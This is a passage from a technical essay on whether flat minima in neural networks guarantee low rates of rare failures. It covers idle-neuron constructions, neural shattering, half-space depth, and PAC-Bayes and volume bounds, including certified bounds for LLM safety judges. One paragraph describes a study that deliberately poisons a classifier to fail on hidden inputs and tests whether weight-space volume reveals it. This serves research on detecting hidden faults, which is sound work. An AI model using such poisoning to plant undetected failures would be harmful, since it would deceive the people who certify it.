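| 100 | 0.76 | 2 | $2 \times 10^{-18}$ |

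(The range in ten dimensions reflects uncertainty about the best packing. The lower figure comes from the doubling argument and the upper one from dividing the area of the sphere by the area of a cap.)

In 100 dimensions, a cap of probability $10^{-6}$ is wide. Its plane is only 0.45 from the centre and its edge is 63 degrees from its tip, so at most two such caps fit without overlapping. In this dimension, the construction gives no useful figure for failure rates until the training set is astronomically large.

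### Failures outside the convex hull

The figures for high dimension are small because the construction is weak, so they are not evidence that flat networks are safe. The construction uses disjoint caps and a height of 1 to make the proof easier, but an idle neuron leaves the sharpness unchanged whatever its height or overlap with others.

The convex hull of the training inputs is the smallest convex region that contains them all, so they all lie on one side of each of its faces. We can start with a flat network that is right everywhere and add a neuron just outside each face that fires only on inputs beyond it. These neurons are all idle, but if their output weights are large and have the same sign, the network fails on practically every input outside the hull. Idle neurons cannot cause failures inside the hull, because each neuron fires on a half-space, and any half-space that reaches inside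 the hull contains a training input.

The plane through a new input, perpendicular to its radius, cuts a cap off the ball. If the cap contains no training input, the new input is outside the hull. With a million training inputs in ten dimensions, each has less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling in the cap when the new input's distance $r$ from the centre exceeds 0.94, and 47% of the ball is that far out. Averaging the chance of an empty cap over all distances shows that at least 43% of new inputs are outside the hull. The same calculation gives at least 0.3% in three dimensions and virtually all in 100. Liang and colleagues remark that learning in high dimensions always seems to amount to extrapolation.

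The argument also gives the theorem's rate. A cap of height $h$ has probability of order $h^{(d+1)/2}$, so a new input within about $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ of the surface has a good chance of falling outside the hull.

So a flat network that never fails on its training points can still fail on 43% of its inputs in ten dimensions and on nearly all of them in a hundred. To fail on 43% in ten dimensions, the network would need at least 3,000 idle neurons, and probably far more, because no empty half-space is likely to hold more than about $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ of the probability. There is no reason to think that gradient descent would produce such a network, but a guarantee based only on flatness and training loss has to hold for it too.

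Trying to preserve the guarantee by using the network only inside the hull would require rejecting at least 43% of inputs in ten dimensions and practically all of them in 100 dimensions.

### Testing a flat network on fresh inputs

The lower bound depends on taking the supremum over networks after the training data are drawn, so the worst network can be one whose mistakes all lie where there are no training data. In a fresh test, the network is fixed before the test inputs are drawn, so it can't be chosen so that its failures miss them.

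For the three-dimensional network that fails on one input in 7,000, about 21,000 fresh inputs give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. For the ten-dimensional network that fails everywhere outside the hull, ten fresh inputs give a more than 99% chance of seeing one. The failures that a flat network can have in high dimension are hard to rule out from the training data, but they can be so common that a very small test would find them.

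The test inputs can come from data the developer already has. A developer with a million labelled examples can set aside 21,000 before training and test the finished network on them. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to networks chosen using all the data in the estimate.

Knowing that a network is flat does not reduce the number of fresh test samples needed either. The $3/p$ rule came from comparing a flawless model with one that differs from it only on a set of probability $p$. If idle neurons cause the difference, both models have the same training loss and the same sharpness, so certifying the flawless one still takes about $3/p$ clean samples. Inspecting the weights might reveal the idle neurons, but that is information beyond flatness.

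### Neural shattering in trained networks

Liang and colleagues found that training produces something similar to the worst case, which the proof alone did not establish. In what they call neural shattering, gradient descent with large steps ends at a flat solution in which each neuron has large weights but fires on very few data points. Together, the neurons' planes cut the training set into small pieces.

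Their main experiment measured how quickly the error falls with more data in one to five dimensions. The true function was linear, the noise had a variance of 1, and the training sets had 32 to 512 examples. Each network had four times as many neurons as training examples, and each result is the median of five runs. In five dimensions, the error of networks trained with $\eta = 0.2$ and no weight decay fell only as about $n^{-0.1}$. With weight decay and $\eta = 0.01$, it fell faster than $n^{-0.5}$ in every dimension. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data at a rate of $n^{-0.1}$, and four times as much at $n^{-0.5}$.

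For five dimensions, the lower bound says only that the worst-case error shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/3}$, so the measured $n^{-0.1}$ is even slower than it requires. Another theorem in the paper covers stable networks that fit every training label at least as closely as the true function does. Their squared error at the training inputs, measured against the true function, shrinks at least as fast as

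$$n^{-(d+3)/(2d^2+6d+3)},$$

which for $d=5$ is $n^{-0.096}$. The agreement with the measured slope is striking but may be a coincidence. Five training sets of at most 512 examples are not much evidence about a limiting rate, and a linear function, which has no bends at all, is far from the worst case.

In the ten-dimensional network trained with large steps, each neuron fired on at most about 10% of the data, which is an example of shattering. This network had an error of 1.105, compared with 0.055 for the network with weight decay. Liang and colleagues appear to measure both errors against the true function at the training inputs. If so, the flat network memorized nearly all the noise, because its error is close to the noise variance.

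In a ten-dimensional ball, the linear target has a variance of $1/12$, so predicting zero everywhere would give a baseline error of about 0.083. The flat network's error was 13 times that baseline. The network trained with weight decay had an error about a third below the baseline, so the gap between the two networks reflects how badly the flat one did more than how well the other learned the function.

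The runs with and without weight decay also used different step sizes, so Liang and colleagues' other experiments help separate the causes. In five dimensions, they varied the step size while keeping the step size times the number of training passes at 10,000. With larger steps, more neurons fired on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the neurons that remained active grew. They also report that large steps gave a worse error than small ones in five dimensions. This goes against the hope that larger steps make a network safer by making it flatter.

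With 1,024 neurons, 512 examples and the step size fixed at $\eta = 0.5$, the share of neurons still active after training rose from zero in one dimension to as much as 65% in six. The training loss fell with each added dimension, while the error against the true function rose.

Shattering also appeared in smaller networks, with 32 to 64 neurons and 1,024 examples, and with only 16 neurons in 32 to 64 dimensions. Networks with GELU, a smooth activation that never switches off completely, also had larger weights on neurons that fired less often. The slowdown in higher dimensions persisted with a quarter of the noise variance and with a target function that has sharp creases.

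Liang and colleagues suggest how training produces such neurons. As a neuron's plane drifts towards the edge of the data, the neuron fires on fewer and fewer examples. Once the network fits those few examples well, they no longer produce a gradient, and the neuron stays where it is with whatever weights it has. A GELU neuron still receives a gradient from the other examples, but it may be too weak to move the neuron back.

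A neuron that rarely fires may have learned a real but uncommon pattern rather than memorized noise. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) found that when a small group of similar examples all push the weights in the same direction, training at the edge of stability can produce neurons that fire selectively on that group. The network may then represent the group by a feature its members share instead of fitting each example separately. Counting rarely firing neurons would therefore not distinguish memorized errors from real patterns.

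All the theorems and most of these experiments are for inputs spread evenly over a ball, where there are a huge number of directions in which a plane can isolate a few points. There are fewer such directions when the data lie in a few lower-dimensional balls, and for that case Liang and colleagues proved bounds that depend on the data's intrinsic dimension rather than the dimension of the input space.

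## How the shape of the data changes the result

Networks trained on images with hundreds of pixels often do well on new images, which is hard to reconcile with a curse of dimensionality for flat solutions. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang and colleagues attribute the conflict to the assumption that inputs fill a ball evenly. Planes can easily cut such inputs into many small pieces, but real data may be much harder to cut up. They use the term data shatterability for how easily data can be cut up this way, and analyse it with half-space depth, a classical idea from statistics.

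### Half-space depth

Every plane through a point $x$ divides the data into two sides. The depth of $x$ is the smallest share of the data that any of these planes leaves on one side:

$$\text{depth}(x) = \inf_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb{P}\big(u\cdot(X - x) \ge 0\big).$$

If data fill an interval evenly, the midpoint has depth 0.5 and a point one twentieth of the way along has depth 0.05. If data fill a ball evenly, the plane through a point that leaves the least data on one side is perpendicular to the radius through that point, so the point's depth is the share of the ball's volume in the cap beyond that plane.

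Liang and colleagues summarize a distribution by an index, defined through the area under a curve, that equals one divided by the average depth of the distribution's points. For an evenly filled ball in $d$ dimensions, the average depth is $2^{-(d+1)}$, so the index is 4 in one dimension, 2,048 in ten and about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ in a hundred. On the surface of a sphere, every point has depth zero, so the index is infinite. They consider the index a good measure of shatterability mainly for distributions that look the same in every direction.

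### Where flatness controls the network

The proof for the ball controlled the network in the core but not in a thin shell near the surface. Depth extends this idea to other distributions. A point is deep if its depth is at least some threshold $T$. A neuron whose plane passes through the deep region has at least a share $T$ of the data on each side, which gives its bend a substantial weight $g$. A neuron whose plane misses the region is either always on or always off there, so it contributes only a linear function. The flatness limit on the weighted sum of the bends therefore also limits their unweighted sum within the deep region.

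As with the shell, the proof assumes the worst about the shallow region and counts only its probability. For networks with bounded outputs, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the generalization gap is at most

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{depth}(X) < T\big) \;+\; g_{\min}(T)^{-d/(2d+3)}\; n^{-(d+3)/(4d+6)},$$

where $g_{\min}(T)$ is the smallest weight of any plane that meets the deep region. Raising $T$ strengthens the control over the deep region but leaves more of the data outside it. Liang and colleagues point out that a single threshold wastes information, because it treats all deep points as if they were only just deep enough.

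In one dimension, flatness can provide assurance, because a flat network cannot have a narrow pocket of failure in the middle of the data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from $-1$ to $1$, the step size is 0.1 and the training loss is zero. The weighted sum of the bends is then at most 9.5, and the weight at the centre is 0.14, so the bends near the centre add up to at most about 68. Suppose also that the true function is a straight line and that the network's error is a triangular spike of height 1. A spike of half-width $w$ needs bends that add up to $4/w$, so $w$ is at least 0.059 and the spike covers at least about 6% of the inputs. With 1,000 training inputs, some would almost certainly lie under the spike, and the training loss would not be zero.

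### Moving the data towards the surface

To see how much the shallow region matters, Liang and colleagues studied distributions on the unit ball that look the same in every direction but differ in how close the data lie to the surface. An input lies within distance $t$ of the surface with probability $t^\alpha$, so a smaller $\alpha$ puts more data near the surface.

The lower bound again places one neuron in each of many disjoint caps. A cap about $\varepsilon$ wide now has a probability of order $\varepsilon^{d-1+2\alpha}$, and there is room for about $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ of them, so together they hold a share of order $\varepsilon^{2\alpha}$. If each cap contains one training input on average, the worst-case error of any estimate of the risk from the training data is at least of order

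$$n^{-2\alpha/(d-1+2\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, the same rate as for the evenly filled ball, because in both cases the probability of a thin outer shell is proportional to its thickness. (The theorem limits the weighted sum of the bends instead of the sharpness, but the networks in its proof are also flat, by the same calculation as for the ball.) In ten dimensions, the bounds are:

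| $\alpha$ | Inputs within 0.1 of the surface | Lower bound on the gap | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | $n^{-0.02}$ | $n^{-0.005}$ |
| 1 | 10% | $n^{-0.18}$ | $n^{-0.04}$ |
| 5 | 0.001% | $n^{-0.53}$ | $n^{-0.10}$ |

Halving the lower bound takes about four times as much data for $\alpha = 5$, but about 70 trillion times as much for $\alpha = 0.1$.

### A flat network that memorizes a sphere

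When all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, flatness gives no protection at all. Liang and colleagues proved that for any $n$ distinct training inputs on a unit sphere, with any labels between $-D$ and $D$, a network with at most $n$ neurons fits every label and has

$$\text{sharpness} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{D^2+2}{n}.$$

The construction works even for the simplest possible task, where the correct output is always 1. Give each training input $x_k$ its own neuron:

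$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1-b_k}\,\max(0,\; x_k\cdot x - b_k).$$

The product $x_k \cdot x$ equals 1 when $x = x_k$ and is smaller everywhere else on the sphere. If the threshold $b_k$ is below 1 but above the product of $x_k$ with every other training input, neuron $k$ fires on $x_k$, where it outputs exactly 1, and on no other training input. The network has zero training loss, but outputs 0 on every input outside the small caps around the training inputs.

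We calculate the sharpness as we did for the caps in the ball. If we scale each neuron so that its output weight is 1, the neurons together add at most $3/n$ to the sharpness and the output bias adds 1. With $n = 60{,}000$ training inputs, the sharpness is at most 1.00005.

This calculation doesn't depend on the thresholds, so we can move them as close to 1 as we like. The caps then shrink towards zero size, and the network is wrong on almost every fresh input. A network with no neurons and an output bias of 1 would be right on every input, and its sharpness is exactly 1. The two networks therefore differ in sharpness by at most 0.00005, but we could almost certainly tell them apart by testing them on one fresh input.

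Weight decay does distinguish the two, because the plain sum of the bends is zero for the perfect network and at least $n/2$ for the one that memorizes. Mixup, a training method that adds weighted averages of pairs of inputs and of their labels, would also expose the memorizing network. The midpoint of two training inputs lies inside the sphere, where this network outputs 0 although the averaged label is 1. The construction requires movable thresholds. If every threshold is zero, each plane passes through the centre and each neuron fires on half of the sphere. In that case, Liang and colleagues bound the gap by about $n^{-1/4}$ for inputs spread evenly over the sphere.

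The construction also works for inputs that don't lie on a sphere, as long as a plane can separate each training input from all the others. For a million inputs spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, such a plane almost certainly exists for every input, so a flat network can memorize them too.

### When the data lie in low-dimensional balls

The favourable result is for inputs drawn from $J$ separate balls, each of dimension $m$, placed in a $d$-dimensional space. The balls are flat pieces, such as line segments for $m=1$ or discs for $m=2$. For all stable networks with bounded outputs, the generalization gap is, with high probability, at most of order

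$$J^{4/m}\, n^{-1/(2m+4)} + J\,n^{-1/2}.$$

The rate is the same as for an $m$-dimensional ball, regardless of $d$, although the omitted constant may still depend on $d$. The factor $J^{4/m}$ is also very loose for small $m$. For 20 lines ($J = 20$, $m = 1$), it is 160,000, while an intermediate step of the proof gives $J^{5/12}$, or about 3.5.

Data on a line in a 500-dimensional space show why $d$ drops out of the rate. Each neuron bends the function at a plane, and a plane that crosses the line meets it at only one point. The part of the neuron's weight vector perpendicular to the line has no effect on its output for these data. A neuron can therefore isolate a few of the inputs only at one of the line's two ends, however many dimensions the surrounding space has.

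This argument needs more than low intrinsic dimension. A circle is one-dimensional, like a line segment, but it is also a sphere in two dimensions. A line can cut any single point off it, so a flat network can memorize any labels on it. The least-squares networks that Nakada and Imaizumi studied adapt to the intrinsic dimension of curved sets, but flatness alone does not produce this adaptation.

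### Bounding rare failures in the favourable case

The theorem gives its tightest bound when the data lie on lines ($m = 1$), where the gap is at most of order $n^{-1/6}$. If a network has zero training loss and a failure means an error of more than 1, the failure rate is at most of the order of the gap. Ignoring constants, bounding the failure rate at $10^{-3}$ then takes $10^{18}$ training examples, while a fresh test can show the same limit with about 3,000 inputs and no failures. For the estimated dimensions of MNIST, 13 to 37, the theorem would require between $10^{90}$ and $10^{234}$ examples.

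These figures come from an upper bound, which may be far from the truth. In the earlier paper by Liang and colleagues, the bound on the squared error at the training inputs shrinks as $n^{-4/11}$ when each input is a single number. It would reach $10^{-3}$ at about $2 \times 10^8$ examples. Their worst-case limit of $n^{-1/2}$ over the whole interval still implies about a million examples, more than 300 times the size of the fresh test.

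A better rate would still limit only the average error. The average squared error can be $10^{-3}$ even if the error is 1 on every input in a group that makes up a thousandth of the data. The proof also gives the weakest control over such small groups. If a ball holds a share $p_j$ of the data, the weight with which flatness limits the bends on it may be only about $p_j^2$ times what it would be if the ball held all the data. For a group that makes up a thousandth of the data, this factor is a millionth, and the group also supplies only a thousandth of the training examples. For lines, these two effects together make the bound on the gap within the group about 18 times as large as for a line that holds all the data.

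The theorem also requires the squared loss. Qiao and Wang's one-dimensional counterexample shows that flatness alone cannot give a similar guarantee under the logistic loss.

### Equal sharpness, different errors

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of the data's shape by training networks of about 1,000 neurons on noisy labels without weight decay. They measured error against the noise-free function at the training inputs, so a high error means the network memorized noise.

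In five dimensions, adding data reduced the error faster when less of the data lay near the surface, as the theory predicts. When the inputs lay on 20 lines, the error fell at almost the same rate in 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions.

Another experiment trained one network on data from a sphere and another on data from 20 lines, both in 50 dimensions. Each had 2,000 training examples, labeled by a quadratic function plus noise with a variance of 1. On the sphere, the network fitted the noisy labels within 2,000 steps and ended with an error of 1.02, about the variance of the noise. On the lines, the error was 0.07. Sharpness stayed near $2/\eta = 5$ in both runs, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so measuring it would not have shown which network had memorized the noise. On the sphere, most neurons fired on less than 10% of the data, while on the lines many fired on 10% to 40%.

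The gap between the two errors overstates the effect of flatness, because the function is much harder to learn on the sphere. A general quadratic function of 50 variables has 1,326 coefficients. Even someone who knew the function was quadratic would get an error of about 0.66 on the sphere with ordinary least squares. On the lines, fitting a separate quadratic to each would give an error of about 0.03. The network's error was about 1.5 times the least-squares error on the sphere and about twice the least-squares error on the lines. Still, the network trained on the sphere memorized practically all the noise, while the one trained on the lines memorized very little.

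Liang and colleagues also compared training on 30,000 MNIST images with training on 30,000 random Gaussian vectors of the same dimension, 784. They labeled both sets with the outputs of a fixed two-layer network plus noise. On the Gaussian vectors, the trained network fitted the label noise within a few hundred steps. On MNIST, its error against the noise-free outputs fell at first and began to rise only after thousands of steps. They think this explains why networks fit random labels faster on Gaussian noise than on real images, as Zhang and colleagues found in 2017.

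Gaussian vectors in 784 dimensions almost all have a length close to 28, so they lie near a sphere and are easy to shatter. MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically have a length of about 9. Larger inputs produce larger gradients, and both runs used the same step size, so some of the difference in speed probably comes from scale rather than shape.

After 5,000 steps on MNIST, shallow images had larger errors than deep ones, including a long tail of very large errors. This supports the division into deep and shallow regions, but the depth values may be unreliable. Exact half-space depth is impractical to compute for 30,000 images of 784 pixels each, and Liang and colleagues do not say what method they used. In so many dimensions, most images probably lie outside the convex hull of the others. Those images would all have the lowest possible depth in the sample, 1/30,000, so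 any differences in their measured depth would come from the approximation.

### Whether rare failures are shallow

For two-layer networks, the theory gives some reason to expect a flat network's rare failures to lie at shallow points, since flatness tightly limits bends only where the data are deep. This would barely narrow the search for failures in high dimension, where almost every input is shallow. In a 100-dimensional ball the average depth is about $4 \times 10^{-31}$, so testing only shallow points would exclude almost no inputs.

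Depth also depends only on the inputs, not on the task. An image halfway between a car and a truck may be hard to classify even though it lies in the middle of the data. A wrong training label can cause an error at any depth.

*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* tested how training at the edge of stability affects different kinds of examples, using 10,000 images of cars and trucks and a network with two hidden layers. When the sharpness reached $2/\eta$, the experimenters split the run into two copies. They let one continue at the edge of stability and halved the step size $\eta$ in the other, which moved it away from the edge for a time. They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, images shifted far from their class centre, and typical images with wrong labels.

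Staying at the edge of stability reduced the loss faster on the shifted and mislabelled images, but more slowly on the typical images and those near the class boundary. Distance from the centre did not explain this by itself, because the effect largely disappeared when the experimenters shifted each image by the same distance but in its own random direction. With the cross-entropy loss, only the mislabelled images benefited.

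These are training losses, so they do not show where the network would fail on new images. But they are evidence against the simple rule that flatness helps with deep points and does not help with shallow ones. The constraint on sharpness slowed learning on images near the class boundary, where a classifier's mistakes are most likely. These images are not necessarily shallow. The pattern also appeared in convolutional and residual networks, though it weakened as the number of classes grew.

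The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, each layer receives the outputs of the layer before it, and a point that is deep among the images may be shallow among those outputs. Liang and colleagues ask whether normalization, which rescales values inside the network to make training easier, speeds up training by making each layer's data easier to shatter. Some versions of normalization scale every vector to the same length before applying learned weights, which places the data on a sphere. It is an open question whether this makes deep networks more prone to rare failures.

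## Measuring flatness by volume: PAC-Bayes bounds and the learning coefficient

Sharpness describes a minimum by its steepest direction, while the volume of the low-loss region around it takes every direction into account. PAC-Bayes theory turns that volume into a bound on the failure rate, and it is the best-developed way to get a numerical bound from flatness. It has produced valid bounds for networks with billions of weights, but all of them are far above one in a million.

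### The cost of choosing weights

Before seeing any data, the developer fixes a probability distribution $P$ over the network's weights, called the prior. A common choice is the distribution from which training draws its starting weights. After training, the developer picks a second distribution $Q$, the posterior, usually a cloud of random perturbations around the trained weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

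$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the two densities. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If $Q$ is just $P$ restricted to a region that holds a share $v$ of the prior probability, the divergence is $\ln(1/v)$, so a larger region has a smaller KL.

Gaussian distributions show the effect weight by weight. Let the prior give weight $i$ a mean of $w_{0,i}$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and let the posterior have mean $w_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. Then

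$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i \left[\ln\frac{\sigma}{s_i} + \frac{s_i^2 + (w_i - w_{0,i})^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12\right].$$

A weight whose posterior equals its prior adds nothing to the KL divergence. If training leaves the weight's mean unchanged but the loss stays low over only a tenth of the prior's spread, the weight adds 1.8 nats. At a hundredth of the spread, it adds 4.1 nats. Over a million weights, the difference between these two cases is 2.3 million nats, the same saving that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber express in bits. Moving a weight's mean by one prior standard deviation also adds half a nat, however flat the loss is at the new position.

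### The bound

Let $\hat e(Q)$ be the average failure rate of networks drawn from $Q$ on the $n$ training examples, and $e(Q)$ their average failure rate on the whole input distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(Q)\,\|\,e(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ is the divergence between two coins with heads probabilities $a$ and $b$.

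The proof starts with one fixed network, for which the training data are a fresh test. For such a network, the average of $\exp(n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat e\|e))$ over possible training sets is at most $2\sqrt n$. Since the prior does not depend on the data, averaging over networks drawn from $P$ preserves this limit. Markov's inequality then keeps the prior average below $2\sqrt n/\delta$ for all but a share $\delta$ of training sets. The last step moves from $P$ to $Q$ with an inequality that holds for any function $X$ of the weights:

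$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^X].$$

The KL term is thus the price of choosing $Q$ after looking at the data.

If no network in $Q$ fails on any training example, the left side of the bound becomes $-\ln(1-p)$, with $p = e(Q)$. This is at least $p$, so

$$p \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

The table gives the number of failure-free training examples this form requires at 95% confidence.

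| KL in nats | $p \le 10^{-3}$ | $p \le 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,200 | 11.8 million |
| 100 | 110,000 | 113 million |
| 5,000 | 5 million | 5 billion |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

If the KL is zero, the developer has learned nothing from the data and uses the prior itself. Even then, the bound needs about four times as many examples as the rule of three. No refinement could bring that number below the rule of three's, because the theorem also covers a prior that puts all its probability on one network, and for that network the training set is a fresh test set.

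### How the dimension gets back in

The input dimension $d$ does not appear in this bound, but the worst-case error of flat networks shrinks only as $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. These results are compatible because a limit on sharpness barely constrains the KL term in the bound.

Two minima with the same sharpness can have very different KL divergences between posterior and prior. Suppose a network has a million weights, a sharpness (largest curvature) of 20 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and perturbations may raise the training loss by 0.01 on average. Near a minimum, the average rise is half the sum of each direction's curvature times its posterior variance. If one direction has curvature 20 and the rest have none, the posterior can have a standard deviation of 0.032 in that direction and match the prior in the others. The KL is then 0.7 nats, excluding the contribution from the distance between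 the posterior and prior means. If all million directions have curvature 20, each standard deviation has to shrink to about 0.00003, and the KL, with the same exclusion, is 7.6 million nats.

The networks behind the lower bound take many nats to specify. With a million training inputs in three dimensions, they have about 1,570 neurons, one in each cap, and they are flat whatever the neurons' signs. Suppose we use the prior most favorable to the bound, which fixes every cap in advance and leaves only the signs uncertain. It spreads its probability evenly over $2^{1570}$ networks, so specifying one takes $1{,}570 \ln 2 \approx 1{,}090$ nats, and the bound is 0.0011. Such a network can have an undetected failure rate of 0.00014, about an eighth of the bound, so the bound holds.

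In $d$ dimensions the number of caps grows as $n^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{n} \propto n^{-2/(d+1)},$$

which is the rate in the lower bound. The dimension has moved into the KL.

An ordinary prior gives a far worse bound for these networks because the neurons need large weights. With a standard normal prior, distance alone adds at least 1,230 nats to the complexity term for each neuron in the three-dimensional example, even with its weights balanced as favourably as possible. The total for all the neurons is 1.9 million nats, which is more than the number of training examples, so the bound exceeds 1. A wider prior reduces the distance term but increases the precision term.

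### From random perturbations to the deployed network

The bound limits the average failure rate of randomly perturbed networks drawn from $Q$, on the distribution that supplied the training data. A company normally deploys the unperturbed network. If $Q$ is continuous over the weights, that network has probability zero under $Q$, so its failure rate could be anything without affecting the average.

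The company could get around this by running many networks drawn from $Q$ on every input and taking a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least half of the draws are wrong, so its failure rate is at most twice the average, but every answer takes many runs. The company could instead draw one network from $Q$ and deploy that. By Markov's inequality, the drawn network has at most a 5% chance of failing more than 20 times as often as the average. Variants of the theorem that compare $Q$ and $P$ only at the drawn weights avoid most of this factor of 20. But the company would still be deploying a perturbed network, which is usually worse than the unperturbed one.

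*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) showed that the approach could give a meaningful bound for a network with far more weights than training examples. Langford and Caruana had obtained meaningful bounds in 2002 for networks with two hidden neurons. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9, then used gradient descent to search for the Gaussian posterior with the lowest bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, so the KL term penalized only the distance that training had moved the weights.

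For a network with 471,000 parameters, the best posterior had a KL of 5,144 nats, and the bound on its error was 16.1%. Across six architectures, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The perturbed networks misclassified about 3.4% of the test images, and the original network misclassified 1.8%. A bound computed from the 10,000 test images would be only half a percentage point above the measured error. Training on random labels raised the KL to 201,131 nats and pushed the bound above 100%, making it vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing general.

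The perturbed networks also failed on 2.8% of the training images, so the zero-error form did not apply. Even with no training errors, a KL of 5,144 nats and 55,000 examples would have given a bound of about 9%.

To certify the deployed network itself, one can round its weights to a few levels and compress the result. Rounding leaves finitely many possible networks, so the prior can give each a positive probability that falls with the length of its code, and $Q$ can put all its probability on one of them. A network with a code of $k$ bits has a KL of about $k\ln 2$ nats. This is still a flatness argument, because a network must tolerate changes to its weights to work well after coarse rounding. But the guarantee applies to the rounded network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier work on Meta's language model LLaMA 2, where the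 bound held for a version with 2-bit weights and not for the original.

### Bounds for language models in 2026

A KL of 5,000 nats corresponds to a code of about 900 bytes. No language model compresses to nearly that size, so recent work counts only the changes from fine-tuning toward the KL. It treats the pretrained model as part of the prior, which is valid as long as nobody used the certification data to build that model.

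Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied this to judges, models that label prompt–response pairs as safe or unsafe. LoRA, the usual fine-tuning method, adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Its adjustments took 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and every resulting bound was vacuous. The paper's variant trains a few numbers per layer, rounds them and shares one scale between all layers. Its smallest form adjusts a judge with 8 billion parameters using 80 bits.

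The table shows their results for Qwen3Guard-8B, one of five judges they tested, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Test error | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2% | 16.9% |

On BeaverTails, the bounds for all five judges lay between 16.9% and 22.6%, close to the measured errors even though the method sets no data aside. However, error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher with the simpler adjustment than with ordinary LoRA.

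The main obstacle to bounding rare failures this way is that the judges err on about one example in six. The length of the code would matter too. If an 80-bit adjustment had made no errors on BeaverTails, the bound on its error rate would be about 0.00024, while the same number of fresh examples with no failures would give a bound of 0.00001.

Lamb and colleagues also compared their PAC-Bayes bounds with bounds computed from held-out data. The held-out bounds were tighter once they held out about 10% of each of the two smallest datasets, or about 1% of Aegis (some 290 examples). Their case for PAC-Bayes is strongest when labels are so scarce that training needs all of them.

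Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds for a 4-billion-parameter model that learned by trial and error to solve problems with checkable answers. They handled the randomness of its answers by treating the noise as part of the input. They first trained a large LoRA adjustment, then trained a tiny one to imitate it and rounded the result. The tiny version kept 84% to 97% of the larger one's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with 439,000 to 2.5 million training problems.

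The bound from Zhu and colleagues adds a compression penalty that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of problems. Reducing it to $10^{-6}$ would take 500 billion problems for every nat of complexity. They also point out that the penalty disappears if there are labelled data that played no part in choosing the model, but using such data amounts to running a fresh test.

### Estimating the volume directly

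In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured how much of the prior lies near a trained network, without constructing a posterior. They moved from the trained weights in random directions until the network's output distribution had changed by 0.01 nats on average, then combined the distances to estimate the volume of the region. Most random directions miss the few in which the region extends furthest, so a plain estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduced this error by sampling directions where the loss is flat more often.

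For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability of drawing an equivalent network at random is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, which corresponds to a KL of about 830 million nats. Even bounding a failure rate at 10% would then take more than 8 billion independent examples without a failure. The true volume may well be larger, but loosening the definition of "equivalent" would not help much. A tenfold looser tolerance multiplied the estimated volume by about $10^{N/2}$ for a network with $N$ parameters, which for Pythia lowers the KL by only about 4%.

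Comparisons between networks seem more useful than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for errors on a separate set of images while it fitted the training data. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, even when they measured volume on clean training images where the two behaved alike. So volume can distinguish networks that training performance does not. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. It also failed on many inputs, so it remains unclear whether a fault that affects one input in a million would detectably change the volume.

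### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, asks how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss on the whole input distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, and apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

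The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it for a single minimum and explains it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights after halving an already small tolerance.

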